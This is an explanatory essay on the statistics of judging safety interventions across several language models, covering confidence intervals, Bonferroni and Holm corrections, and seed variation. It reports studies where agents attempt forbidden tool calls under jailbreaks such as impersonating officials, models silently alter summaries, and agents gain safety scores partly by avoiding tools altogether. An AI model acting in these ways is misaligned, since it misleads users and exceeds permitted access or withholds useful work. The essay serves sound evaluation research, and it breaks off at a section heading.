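# What should count as evidence that a safety intervention works across many models

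## The question, the two errors and a six-model example

A safety intervention, often called a mitigation, is a change a developer makes to an AI model or its surroundings to reduce harmful behaviour. It may be a paragraph of instructions in the prompt, a filter on the model's output or a round of extra training. Language models differ in design and training, so a developer who wants others to adopt an intervention will usually try it on several models, and the results seldom agree. Suppose it helps four models out of six, does next to nothing in the fifth and seems to make the sixth slightly worse. The developer will often write that the intervention "works across models". Researchers in medicine, drug regulation and language processing have long faced the same problem with tumour types or datasets instead of models, and they have settled on quite different rules for solving it.

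*Chain of Risk* (2026) contains a real sentence of this kind, about a method for steering reasoning models away from unsafe output. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, the method cut unsafe responses by about 41 per cent over two safety test sets and lowered general ability by 1.8 points. Safety improved less in a smaller model of the same line. It improved a good deal in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, but that model lost the most general ability. The paper concludes that steering is "effective across models", although the trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on the model. The wording is fair about the direction of the effect, since safety improved in all three.

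A change to the prompt can also make a model worse. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied models that silently alter a document's claims when a user asks for a summary of unsafe or sensitive material. They tried a corrective prompt on 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from successive stages of the same training) in eight model families, and also asked the models to reason step by step before summarising. They measured the gap in faithfulness between documents that agree with a model's beliefs and documents that conflict with them. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to reason widened that gap from 26.1 to 40.7 percentage points. Smaller models, and those with less safety training, hedged and gave open disclaimers instead. Zahraei and colleagues concluded that prompting does not solve the problem. An average over the 22 checkpoints, reported alone,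 would not have shown how much worse the Llama model became.

### Five claims in one phrase

"Works across models" can mean at least five things:

- the intervention works in at least one of the tested models;
- it works in each model that the developer names, which may be A, B and C or may be all six;
- it works in at least r of the tested models, where r is a number such as four, and the developer does not say which four;
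- it works on average over the tested models;
- it will work in the next model, which nobody has tested.

"Works" here means only that the true effect is above zero. A developer may well set a higher bar.

Most of these distinctions come from medicine. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) complained that researchers who combine clinical studies tend to report the average effect and little else. They wanted separate answers on whether an effect exists in any study, whether it has the same direction in all of them, how large it is on average and what a new study would find.

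*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) examines the counting claim for algorithms compared over many datasets. Showing that one algorithm beats another on at least one dataset gives no evidence of consistency. Showing that it wins on all of them is often too strict a requirement, because it takes a significant result on every dataset. The paper's compromise is to test whether the algorithm wins on at least a certain number. For safety interventions, the evidence may be strong enough to show that an intervention works in at least four models but too weak to identify which four. Someone who runs only model C may then still not know whether the intervention works in it.

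Readers are most likely to over-read averages. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of human albumin for critically ill patients, whose findings differed by no more than chance would explain, with 80 invented studies whose effects were scattered widely in both directions. The two collections had the same average effect and the same margin of error. A doctor who saw only the average would draw the same conclusion from both, although the treatment helps in some of the invented studies and harms in others.

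Across six models, an effect of 30 points in one and nothing in the other five averages 5 points. Conversely, an intervention that gains 2 points in five models and loses 16 in the sixth averages −1 point, even though it works in five of the six. A partial safeguard is to recompute the average with each model left out in turn. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does this for training interventions on eleven models. SmolLM3-3B responded very strongly, but results for the remaining models were also positive overall. The check rules out an average that rests on a single outlier, but it doesn't establish how many of the other models improved. The averaged figure in this paper also takes the best of three training methods for each model, so it is a best case that no single method necessarily achieves.

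Findings from the tested models apply to an untested one only if we assume that it resembles them in the ways that matter, and somebody has to argue for that assumption. *Analyzing Clustered Data*, a guide to studies that measure the same people repeatedly, takes the strict view that conclusions hold only for the subjects studied if the analyst treats those subjects as fixed, meaning that a repeat of the experiment would use the same ones. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless thought prediction might be the most relevant result, since people usually review past research to act on it somewhere new.

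An intervention that works in all six models also works in at least four, in at least one and on average. But a positive average implies only that the intervention works in at least one model.

### From a measured difference to a claim

For a single model, the effect of the intervention is the change it causes in a safety score, in percentage points, and it is positive when the model becomes safer. If a developer measures an effect of 5.5 points, another test of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure, so the estimate will differ from the true effect by some amount. The standard error is the typical size of that error.

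Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models. When every answer counts as either safe or unsafe, the standard error of the score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of safe answers and n the number of questions. With half the answers safe on 800 questions this comes to about 1.8 points. An effect is a difference between two scores, one with the intervention and one without. If the developer used a separate set of 800 questions for each, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. Putting the same questions to the model both times usually brings it down, because a question that trips the model in one condition tends to trip it in the other. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practicable.

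A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For an estimate of 5.5 points with a standard error of 2.5, that is 0.6 to 10.4 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95 per cent is how often such intervals contain the true effect in the long run if the assumptions behind them are correct, while any single interval either contains it or does not.

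The p-value is the probability that, if the intervention did nothing, chance would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as 5.5 points. The estimate lies 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.028. The p-value is "two-sided" because it counts estimates at least that far from zero in either direction, which suits safety work, where an intervention can backfire.

This does not mean that the intervention has a 2.8 per cent chance of being useless. The calculation assumes that the intervention is useless and gives a probability for the data, so it cannot also give the probability that the assumption is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that confusion between the two probabilities was widespread among students,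 clinicians and researchers, and even among people who teach statistical methods.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and many then claim an effect. This rule can lead to a false claim (type I error) that an intervention works where it does not, or a missed effect (type II error), where the test fails to detect an intervention that works. The threshold directly controls only the rate of false claims. At 5 per cent, a useless intervention produces a significant result in one model out of twenty on average, as an apparent gain or harm. How often the test misses a real effect depends on the size of that effect and on the standard error.

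Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. With a standard error of 2.5 points, an estimate has to reach 4.9 points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, the estimate will be significant only about 52 per cent of the time, and power does not reach 80 per cent until the true effect is 7 points. If an intervention truly improves all six models by 5 points each and the tests are independent, all six results will be significant only about 2 per cent of the time. Anyone who requires significance in every model would therefore almost always fail to recognise that the intervention works in all six.

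Adding questions helps an evaluation detect small differences, but the number needed can be large. In one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming no randomness in the model's answers.

Low power also makes a non-significant result poor evidence of no effect. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard formula gives a combined p-value of 0.01. This supports only the claim that the effect exists in at least one of the five studies.

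Testing several models gives several chances to err, which statisticians measure with two rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false claim across the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all claims. Keeping the error rate of each test at 5 per cent does not guarantee that either of these rates stays at 5 per cent. Dror and colleagues therefore reject counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05 and reporting the count as a finding. Over 100 datasets with no true difference, this method yields five false claims on average.

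### Four layers of chance

A standard error accounts only for the sources of random variation that the analyst included in it. A test of a safety intervention on several models has four sources of random variation.

One source of noise is the draw of test questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Even if both models would give the same answers again, the one with 52 is not reliably better, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have reversed the order. The number a model gets right varies by about 5 from one draw of questions to the next.

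The answers also add noise. A language model ordinarily picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer now and an unsafe one a minute later. A developer can average out this randomness, unlike that from the draw of questions, by asking each question several times. How much this helps depends on the test. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats removes more than two thirds. Wang measured both sources of noise over many evaluations and found that in paired comparisons the answers typically contribute more than the questions do, which makes repeated asking worthwhile.

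When the intervention is a training method, training adds its own variation. The developer makes one training run out of many possible ones, and runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different models. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The draw of questions accounted for an uncertainty of only ±3.4 points, and the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

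Their training taught models to reason in Greek and had nothing to do with safety, and three runs are too few to estimate the spread, especially when one is so far from the others. Even so, a developer who trains each model once with the intervention and once without should worry about variation between runs. Wang groups training seeds with sampled answers, but for judging an intervention it is safer to keep them separate, because even ten thousand answers from one trained model don't show how a second run would have turned out. Prompts and filters don't add this layer of variation because they involve no training.

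The last issue is the choice of models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, warns that findings in GPT-4 do not automatically hold in LLaMA or Claude, because differences in architecture and training can make systems that look alike work differently. Also, nobody draws models at random from a list of all models. Higgins and colleagues make a parallel point about medical studies, which researchers design in light of earlier results. A long list of models can also contain less variety than its length suggests. The 22 checkpoints that Zahraei and colleagues tested belong to eight families, and several are stages of the same training process.

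Which layers matter depends on the claim. Evidence that a prompt makes one particular model safer must account for variation across questions and answers. Evidence that a training method makes that model safer must also account for variation across seeds. For a claim about the next model, the evidence must account for every layer that applies, including the choice of models.

### Six invented results

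The numbers below are invented. A developer has tried one intervention on six models, A to F, and the standard error for each model is 2.5 points.

| Model | Effect (points) | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.1 to 14.9 | 0.00006 |
| B | 7.5 | 2.6 to 12.4 | 0.0027 |
| C | 6.5 | 1.6 to 11.4 | 0.0093 |
| D | 5.5 | 0.6 to 10.4 | 0.028 |
| E | 1.5 | −3.4 to 6.4 | 0.55 |
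| F | −2.5 | −7.4 to 2.4 | 0.32 |

The example assumes that the standard error of 2.5 points is known and covers all the chance variation within a model, leaving out only the variation from the choice of models. In practice, developers have to estimate the standard error and can get it wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas, which rely on large numbers of questions, understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred.

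Four of the six models pass the 5 per cent threshold with no correction for the number of tests. This does not show that the intervention works in those four and fails in the other two. D passes and E does not, but their effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, and a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.26. Greenland and colleagues warn that two results on opposite sides of 0.05 need not conflict. The interval for E extends up to 6.4 points, so its true effect could be as large as the one measured in D. The developer also has not shown that the intervention harms F, whose interval includes gains of up to 2.4 points.

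Very different sets of true effects could also produce a count of four. For example, an intervention with a true effect of exactly 6 points in every model would, with this standard error, pass in four of the six on average. Here, though, the measured effects in A and F are 12.5 points apart, which is too much for chance even between the two extremes of six. Some of the variation must be heterogeneity, meaning real differences in how the models respond.

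Each later case applies its own rule to these six results. A correction for multiple tests can remove D from the list, for instance, while a method that pools information across models will move the estimate for F towards the other models' estimates.

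## A safety prompt on six agents: testing each model separately

The most direct way to judge an intervention on several models is to test each model separately and list the ones that pass. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested prompts this way on six AI agents, language models that can use tools, for instance to query a database or export a file. They suspected that an agent might refuse a harmful request in words but still carry it out through a tool, so they scored both the agents' actions and their text.

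The agents worked in mock offices from six fields, including finance, law and school administration. In each field, seven scenarios involved requests for data that the agent had no right to use. Most used a jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to drop its safeguards), such as posing as a senior official. Each scenario had two wordings, making 84 prompts in total. An answer counted as safe if the agent attempted no forbidden tool call.

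The intervention was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. There were three versions:

- neutral, which told the agent to use the available tools to help the user;
- safety-reinforced, which added a paragraph telling the agent to check that each action was authorised, to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain any refusal;
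- tool-encouraging, which added a paragraph telling the agent to call tools first and to use every tool that might help.

Cartagena and Teixeira gave every model each prompt nine times under each version: three times without monitoring, three times with silent monitoring and three times with software that blocked forbidden calls. A blocked attempt still counted as unsafe. Pooling the three conditions gave about 756 answers for each model and version.

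| Model | Neutral (% safe) | Safety-reinforced (% safe) | Tool-encouraging (% safe) | Effect of the safety paragraph (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 95 | 74 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 42 |
| Grok | 33 | 57 | 24 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 38 | 50 | 17 |
| Kimi | 30 | 64 | 25 | 34 |
| GLM | 23 | 60 | 15 | 37 |

The safety paragraph raised the safety rates of all six agents, by 28 points on average. Much of the gain came from answers in which the agent called no tools. The share of such answers from GPT-5.2 rose from 22 to 67 per cent. When it did call a tool, the safe share rose only from 11 to 15 per cent, and Grok's stayed at 15. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore treat their score as a record of behaviour, not a measure of how well a model tells permitted actions from forbidden ones. An agent that calls no tools can't misuse them, but it may not get much work done. A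 significance test on the safety rates would not have shown how much of the gain came from avoiding tools.

### Eighteen comparisons and nine answers per prompt

Three versions of the prompt make three pairs, so six models give 18 comparisons. Cartagena and Teixeira planned all 18 and ran a z-test on each, which divides the difference between two safety rates by its standard error. All 18 p-values were below 0.05. To allow for the number of tests, they lowered the threshold to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, and 16 comparisons still passed. The other two were small drops in safety under the tool-encouraging prompt, in Claude (p = 0.007) and Kimi (p = 0.017).

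The 16 include an unexpected result, in which encouraging tool use raised DeepSeek's safety rate from 21 to 50 per cent, mainly because DeepSeek responded by calling fewer tools. Only the six comparisons between the neutral and safety-reinforced prompts test whether the safety paragraph works. All six passed, and the safety rate rose in each.

However, the standard errors behind these p-values are probably too small. The z-test treats the 756 answers as independent, but they come from 84 prompts with nine answers each. A model that gives in to a fake emergency once will probably do so again, especially at the low temperature used here, which makes the choice of words less random. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their repeated runs are correlated and call the test anti-conservative, meaning that it produces false positives more often than its stated rate. In the extreme case, where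 a model always reacts to a prompt the same way, nine answers contain no more information than one, and the true standard error is √9 = 3 times the calculated one.

They repeated the tests 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per configuration, or about 84 answers per model and version. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons stayed significant, including all six gains from the safety paragraph, and the other three had the smallest effects. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from counting the same behaviour several times. But the check cannot have held every model to the corrected threshold of 0.0028. With 84 answers on each side, DeepSeek's gain of 17 points has a p-value of roughly 0.015, which is below 0.05 but well above that threshold.

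The z-test also doesn't account for every version using the same 84 prompts. This flaw works in the opposite direction from the first, because a paired comparison, which Miller recommends, would usually have given smaller standard errors. Grouping the nine answers to each prompt and then pairing the prompts across versions would have fixed both problems.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose an intervention has no effect in any of six models, and each model is tested separately at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim of an effect is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. With 18 independent tests, it is about 60 per cent.

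The Bonferroni correction, which Cartagena and Teixeira used, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six tests it becomes 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and the developer claims an effect in every model whose p-value is at or below that. This works because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the chances for each test, and six chances of 0.0083 add up to 0.05. The tests don't have to be independent, which is useful when all the models face the same prompts. In the six-model example, A (p = 0.00006) and B (0.0027) pass, C (0.0093) narrowly fails, and D (0.028) fails by a wide margin.

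The Bonferroni correction reduces power. In the six-model example, it raises the threshold for significance from 4.9 to 6.6 points and lowers the chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points from 80 to about 56 per cent. If the intervention improved all six models by 7 points, the tests would miss the improvement in an average of 2.6 models with the correction, compared with 1.2 without it. Restoring the original power would take about 54 per cent more questions.

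*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a way to recover some of this power without allowing more false claims. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/6. If it passes, the developer compares the next with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on. The developer stops at the first p-value that fails and makes no claim about that model or any ranked after it.

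| Step | Model | p-value | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.00006 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | claim an effect |
| 2 | B | 0.0027 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | claim an effect |
| 3 | C | 0.0093 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | claim an effect |
| 4 | D | 0.028 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | stop |

The threshold can rise as the developer makes claims without pushing the chance of a false claim above 0.05. Suppose the intervention is useless in D, E and F. Before making a first false claim, the developer can have made at most three claims, all of them true, about A, B and C. At least three models are then still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. A false claim therefore requires D, E or F to produce a p-value of 0.05/3 or less. Each has at most a 0.05/3 chance of doing so, so the chance that any of them does is at most 0.05. The same argument works for any number of models in which the intervention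 is useless.

Holm's procedure allows every claim that Bonferroni's does, because its first threshold is the same and all the later ones are higher. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. The chance of detecting both moderate effects rises from 0.439 with Bonferroni's procedure to 0.565 with his. He concluded that his procedure should replace Bonferroni's wherever people use Bonferroni's. In *Mind the GAP*, the two comparisons that failed had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017, which are below Holm's thresholds of 0.025 and 0.05. All 18 comparisons would have passed under Holm, with the same nominal protection against false claims.

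Holm's procedure does not provide narrower confidence intervals. A developer who wants all six intervals to contain their true effects at once 95 per cent of the time still has to widen each one to the Bonferroni width. The interval for C then runs from −0.1 to 13.1 points and includes zero, even though Holm's procedure supports a claim about C. For samples of fewer than 100, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals based on a closely related correction, Šidák's. For six independent tests, Šidák's threshold is 0.0085 and Bonferroni's is 0.0083, so the intervals are only slightly narrower.

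### Which tests belong together

Both procedures depend on the number of tests, and researchers disagree about which tests to count. Statisticians call the set of tests that share a correction a family. Cartagena and Teixeira put all their models and pairs of prompts into one family of 18 tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether models have consistent preferences, corrects within each model but not across models, and it limits the expected share of findings that are false instead of the chance of any false finding. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) has one family for its 16 main results and another for 24 robustness checks. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, has the broadest rule, which is to count every comparison the researchers performed, including any they did not report.

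The choice of family can change the result. DeepSeek's gain from the safety paragraph has a cautious p-value of 0.015, based on 84 answers per version. In a family of all 18 comparisons, with p-values recalculated in the same way, it is the twelfth smallest, so its Holm threshold is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and it fails. In a family of only the six tests of the safety paragraph, it is the largest, so its threshold is 0.05 and it passes.

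Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that a claim about a single model needs no correction for multiple testing. If a developer tests model C at the 5 per cent level and the intervention has no effect there, the chance of a false claim about C is 5 per cent, however many other models the developer tests. Testing more models does raise the chance of at least one false claim across the set, which matters to someone who would take any single success as proof that the intervention works in at least one model. A developer who corrects for six tests and then discusses each model separately loses statistical power for a guarantee that none of those claims relies on. In a review Rubin cites, all 109 psychology papers that used corrections interpreted their tests individually.

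It also seems odd that the evidence about C should depend on what else the developer measured. If the developer had added two more benchmarks and obtained twelve unremarkable results, the family would grow to 18, the threshold for C would be 0.05/16, or 0.003, and the claim about C would fail. The claim would survive if the developer published each model's results in a separate paper. Medical researchers have made a similar argument about trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014) reports that one side of the debate considers correction unnecessary because nobody would ask for it if each treatment had had its own trial.

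One reason to correct is that the usual statistical guarantees fail once researchers or readers pick out findings after seeing the data (Benjamini 2020, *Selective Inference*). Benjamini describes a reanalysis of about 100 psychology studies that other teams had tried to replicate. After a fairly lenient correction, 22 main findings were no longer significant, and 21 of those had failed to replicate. Only about a third of all the main findings replicated, but 21 out of 22 is still well above the overall failure rate.

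Medicine has not settled whether trials of several treatments should correct for multiple tests. Wason and colleagues recommend correction when a confirmatory trial tests several doses of the same drug, but found the literature unclear on trials of separate treatments. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue against requiring it for distinct treatments. Wason and colleagues' reasons for correcting include closely related hypotheses, a large number of tests and a single party that stands to gain, all of which apply to a developer who tests one intervention on many models. But relatedness is hard to judge. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, had two reviewers rate how closely the treatments in each of 97 British trials were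 related, and in 37 trials the reviewers disagreed or were unsure. Of the 90 trials with results to analyse, 33 corrected for multiple tests and 34 did not mention the issue.

Rubin and Benjamini are closer than they seem, because both want the correction to fit the claim. A workable rule is to count every result that could have led the developer to make the same claim. If success on any one of three benchmarks would have led the developer to write "works across models", all three belong in the family. If the developer tried five drafts of a safety paragraph and reported the best, all five count. The developer can avoid correcting for all five by choosing the draft on one set of scenarios and testing it on a fresh set. In *Mind the GAP*, the comparisons with the tool-encouraging prompt could not have shown that the safety paragraph improves on the neutral prompt, so a family of six is enough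 for that claim.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reject a wrong statement more readily when it seems to come from outside, for instance from a user or a tool, than when it appears in their own reasoning. The study tried four ways of making the statement seem external in 12 combinations of model and task, and counted a combination as a success if any of the four had a significant effect. Even Rubin would correct for multiple tests here, because each combination had four chances to succeed by luck. Across all 48 tests, 28 remained significant after Holm's correction, and the number of successful combinations fell only from 10 to 9.

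### One row per model

An operator who runs only DeepSeek has little use for a verdict on six models and is better served by a table with one row per model. The intervals in that table need no correction for this reader. Wason and colleagues likewise see no need to adjust an interval that only summarises the uncertainty about one treatment. To be cautious, the intervals below use a sample size of 84 answers per version instead of 756.

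| Model | Effect of the safety paragraph (points) | 95% confidence interval | Still unsafe with the paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15 | 5 to 25 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 28 to 56 | 27 |
| Grok | 24 | 9 to 39 | 43 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 3 to 31 | 62 |
| Kimi | 34 | 20 to 48 | 36 |
| GLM | 37 | 23 to 51 | 40 |

The DeepSeek operator can see that the paragraph probably helps, that the gain could be as small as 3 points, and that the agent still attempts something forbidden in most of these scenarios. Claude gained the least from the paragraph and was the safest model with it. The statement that the paragraph "works in all six models" is true but omits these details.

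A reader can rely on an uncorrected row only if they would have looked at it whatever it showed. Suppose an intervention adds exactly 5 points in each of six models, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.5. The largest of the six estimates will average 8.2 points, and its 95 per cent interval will contain the true effect only 86 per cent of the time. If the intervention has no effect in any model, the largest estimate will still average 3.2 points, and in about one study in seven at least one model will show a significant gain.

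Benjamini gives two examples of such rows reaching an abstract. One study examined more than 100 foods for a link with prostate cancer, and its abstract named the three with significant results: tomatoes, tomato sauce and pizza. Other papers have cited it nearly 2,000 times, but four of six later meta-analyses were inconclusive. Another study looked at eight associations between flu vaccination in pregnancy and autism in the child, and its abstract reported a raised risk only for vaccination in the first three months. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result did not include the value for no effect, but after a Bonferroni correction the p-value was well above 0.05. Readers could not tell from the interval alone that the result was the most striking of eight.

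The largest gain in *Mind the GAP* is too big to be mainly luck, but reporting it alone would mislead readers. "Up to 42 points" describes GPT-5.2. The other five models gained 25 points on average, and one of them, Claude, gained only 15.

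## Retrained copies of one model: what counts as an independent repeat

Cartagena and Teixeira could repeat their test on the same six agents as often as they liked, because a safety paragraph doesn't change the model. When the intervention is a training method, a good score may only reflect a lucky training run, and the developer has to train again with a different seed to find out.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, did this for a safeguard, a separate model that labels a user's request and a chatbot's response as each harmful or harmless, and also labels whether the response is a refusal. RealGuard reasons in its internal states without producing text, which makes it 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, an earlier safeguard that writes out its reasons before giving the labels. They trained RealGuard at three sizes, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable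 numbers inside a model), and made three runs at each size that differed only in the seed. They scored each run by its average F1 over the three labelling tasks. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Size | GuardReasoner | RealGuard (mean of three runs) | Standard deviation between runs | Gain | 95% confidence interval | p-value | p-value after Holm |
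|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.67 | 82.88 | 0.17 | 1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 | 0.0062 | 0.0123 |
| 3B | 82.52 | 84.28 | 0.20 | 1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 | 0.0041 | 0.0123 |
| 8B | 83.95 | 84.91 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 0.0050 | 0.0123 |

The p-values come from t-tests, a version of the z-test for small samples. For three runs, the standard error of the gain is the standard deviation across runs divided by √3, so the gain at 1B is 12.6 standard errors. All nine runs beat the GuardReasoner model of the same size, and all three gains remain significant after Holm's correction.

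However, the test treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number. That is fine for deciding whether to replace a published GuardReasoner model already in use, but it is not enough to show that silent reasoning is the better method, because GuardReasoner's score also came from a training run and would have been different with another seed. If GuardReasoner varies between seeds as much as RealGuard does, with a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the gain is s√(1/3 + 1) instead of s√(1/3), exactly twice as large. The three p-values rise to 0.024, 0.016 and 0.019, and Holm's correction raises all of them to 0.048. The gains still pass, but only just, and the assumption of equal variation can't be checked with only one GuardReasoner model per size.

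Every RealGuard run also starts from the published GuardReasoner model of its size and trains it further. The three repeats therefore share all the earlier training, and some of the gain might come from the extra training alone. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving GuardReasoner more of its original kind of training. It scored 0.65, 1.63 and 1.41 points below RealGuard at the three sizes. This comparison is fairer, but it compares only single runs. If both methods vary between seeds by about 0.17 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.24, so even the smallest of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

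Retraining a model doesn't show whether a result depends on the choice of test. On 3,095 adversarial examples, RealGuard scored 2.8 points below GuardReasoner at 1B, matched it at 3B, and scored 1.0 point below it at 8B.

### What three runs can show

When the standard error is estimated from only three runs, an estimate has to be at least 4.30 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level, rather than the usual 1.96. Three runs give only two independent pieces of information about the spread, called degrees of freedom, because one is used up in estimating the mean. With so little information, the standard deviation of three runs comes out at less than half its true value about 22 per cent of the time. A developer who kept the 1.96 threshold would find a significant effect of a useless method 19 per cent of the time instead of 5.

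RealGuard's gains easily exceed the higher threshold of 4.30, but that threshold assumes that scores from different seeds are normally distributed. Without that assumption, three runs provide very little evidence. If a useless method is equally likely to score above or below a fixed reference, all three runs will fall on the same side of it one time in four. The p-value is then 0.25, compared with 0.006 from the t-test.

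A permutation test compares two groups of runs without assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. If a developer makes three runs with an intervention and three without, there are 20 ways to assign the labels "with" and "without" to the six scores. If the intervention does nothing, the labels are arbitrary. The two-sided p-value is the share of the 20 assignments that produce a difference, in either direction, at least as large as the real one. Even if every run with the intervention beats every run without it, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. Three runs per group therefore cannot give a significant result at the 5 per cent level. With four runs per group, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With five, it is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six models.

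Scores from repeated runs may not follow a bell curve. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek reasoning runs scored far below the other two. In that run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others. They suspect an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. If one run in three fails like this, a developer who makes three runs has a 30 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and if one in ten fails, the chance is 73 per cent. When no failure appears, the three runs would agree closely and the standard error in the t-test would be small.

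Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs they would have needed. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference requires about 11 runs of each version, and a 3.2-point difference requires about 40. Both were beyond their budget. RealGuard's nine runs took about 612 GPU-hours in total, and its scores varied far less between seeds, so three runs could detect much smaller differences.

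### The six models with estimated standard errors

The six-model example has so far used a known standard error of 2.5 points. Suppose instead that the developer trains each model three times with the intervention and three times without, and that the estimated standard error is 2.5 in every model. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 points between runs. Each model now has four degrees of freedom, two from each group of runs, and an effect has to reach 6.9 points instead of 4.9 to be significant.

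| Model | Effect (points) | p-value, standard error known | p-value, estimated from the model's own runs | p-value, variance pooled over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.00006 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.0027 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| C | 6.5 | 0.0093 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| D | 5.5 | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.038 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| F | −2.5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

When the developer estimates each model's standard error separately, only A and B pass without a correction. None passes after Bonferroni or Holm, because the smallest p-value, 0.016, is above the first threshold of 0.0083. None passes under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure either, a more lenient rule that limits the false discovery rate. The effects and standard errors are the same as before, so the developer loses every corrected claim only because it is less sure how large the standard errors are.

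The developer can avoid much of this loss by averaging the six models' variances into one estimate of run-to-run variation, which has 24 degrees of freedom, and using it for every model. The developer still estimates each model's effect separately. In the last column of the table, four models pass without correction, as they did when the standard error was known, and A and B pass under Bonferroni. Holm's procedure no longer adds C, whose p-value of 0.016 is above its threshold of 0.0125.

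Pooling the variance assumes that scores vary between seeds by the same amount in every model. Suppose the true standard error is 5 points in A and about 1.6 in each of the other five models. The pooled figure is still about 2.5, which is far too small for A. If the intervention did nothing in A, the developer would find a significant effect there about 30 per cent of the time. In the other models, the test would be too strict.

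With three runs per model, it is hard to check the assumption that the models have equal spreads. RealGuard's average scores had similar standard deviations at the three sizes (0.17, 0.20 and 0.12), but on the task of spotting harmful requests the standard deviations were 0.11, 0.90 and 0.71, the largest about eight times the smallest. Even if the true spreads were equal, three runs at each of three sizes would produce a ratio this large about one time in fifteen, so this is not clear evidence that the assumption is wrong. A developer who pools should therefore also publish each model's own standard deviation, so that readers can see whether one model is much less stable than the rest.

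Pooling looks reasonable for RealGuard's average score, and it raises the degrees of freedom from two to six. The comparison that allows for variation in GuardReasoner passed only narrowly before, but with pooling it gives p-values of 0.0025 or lower at all three sizes.

### Repeated answers and repeated training

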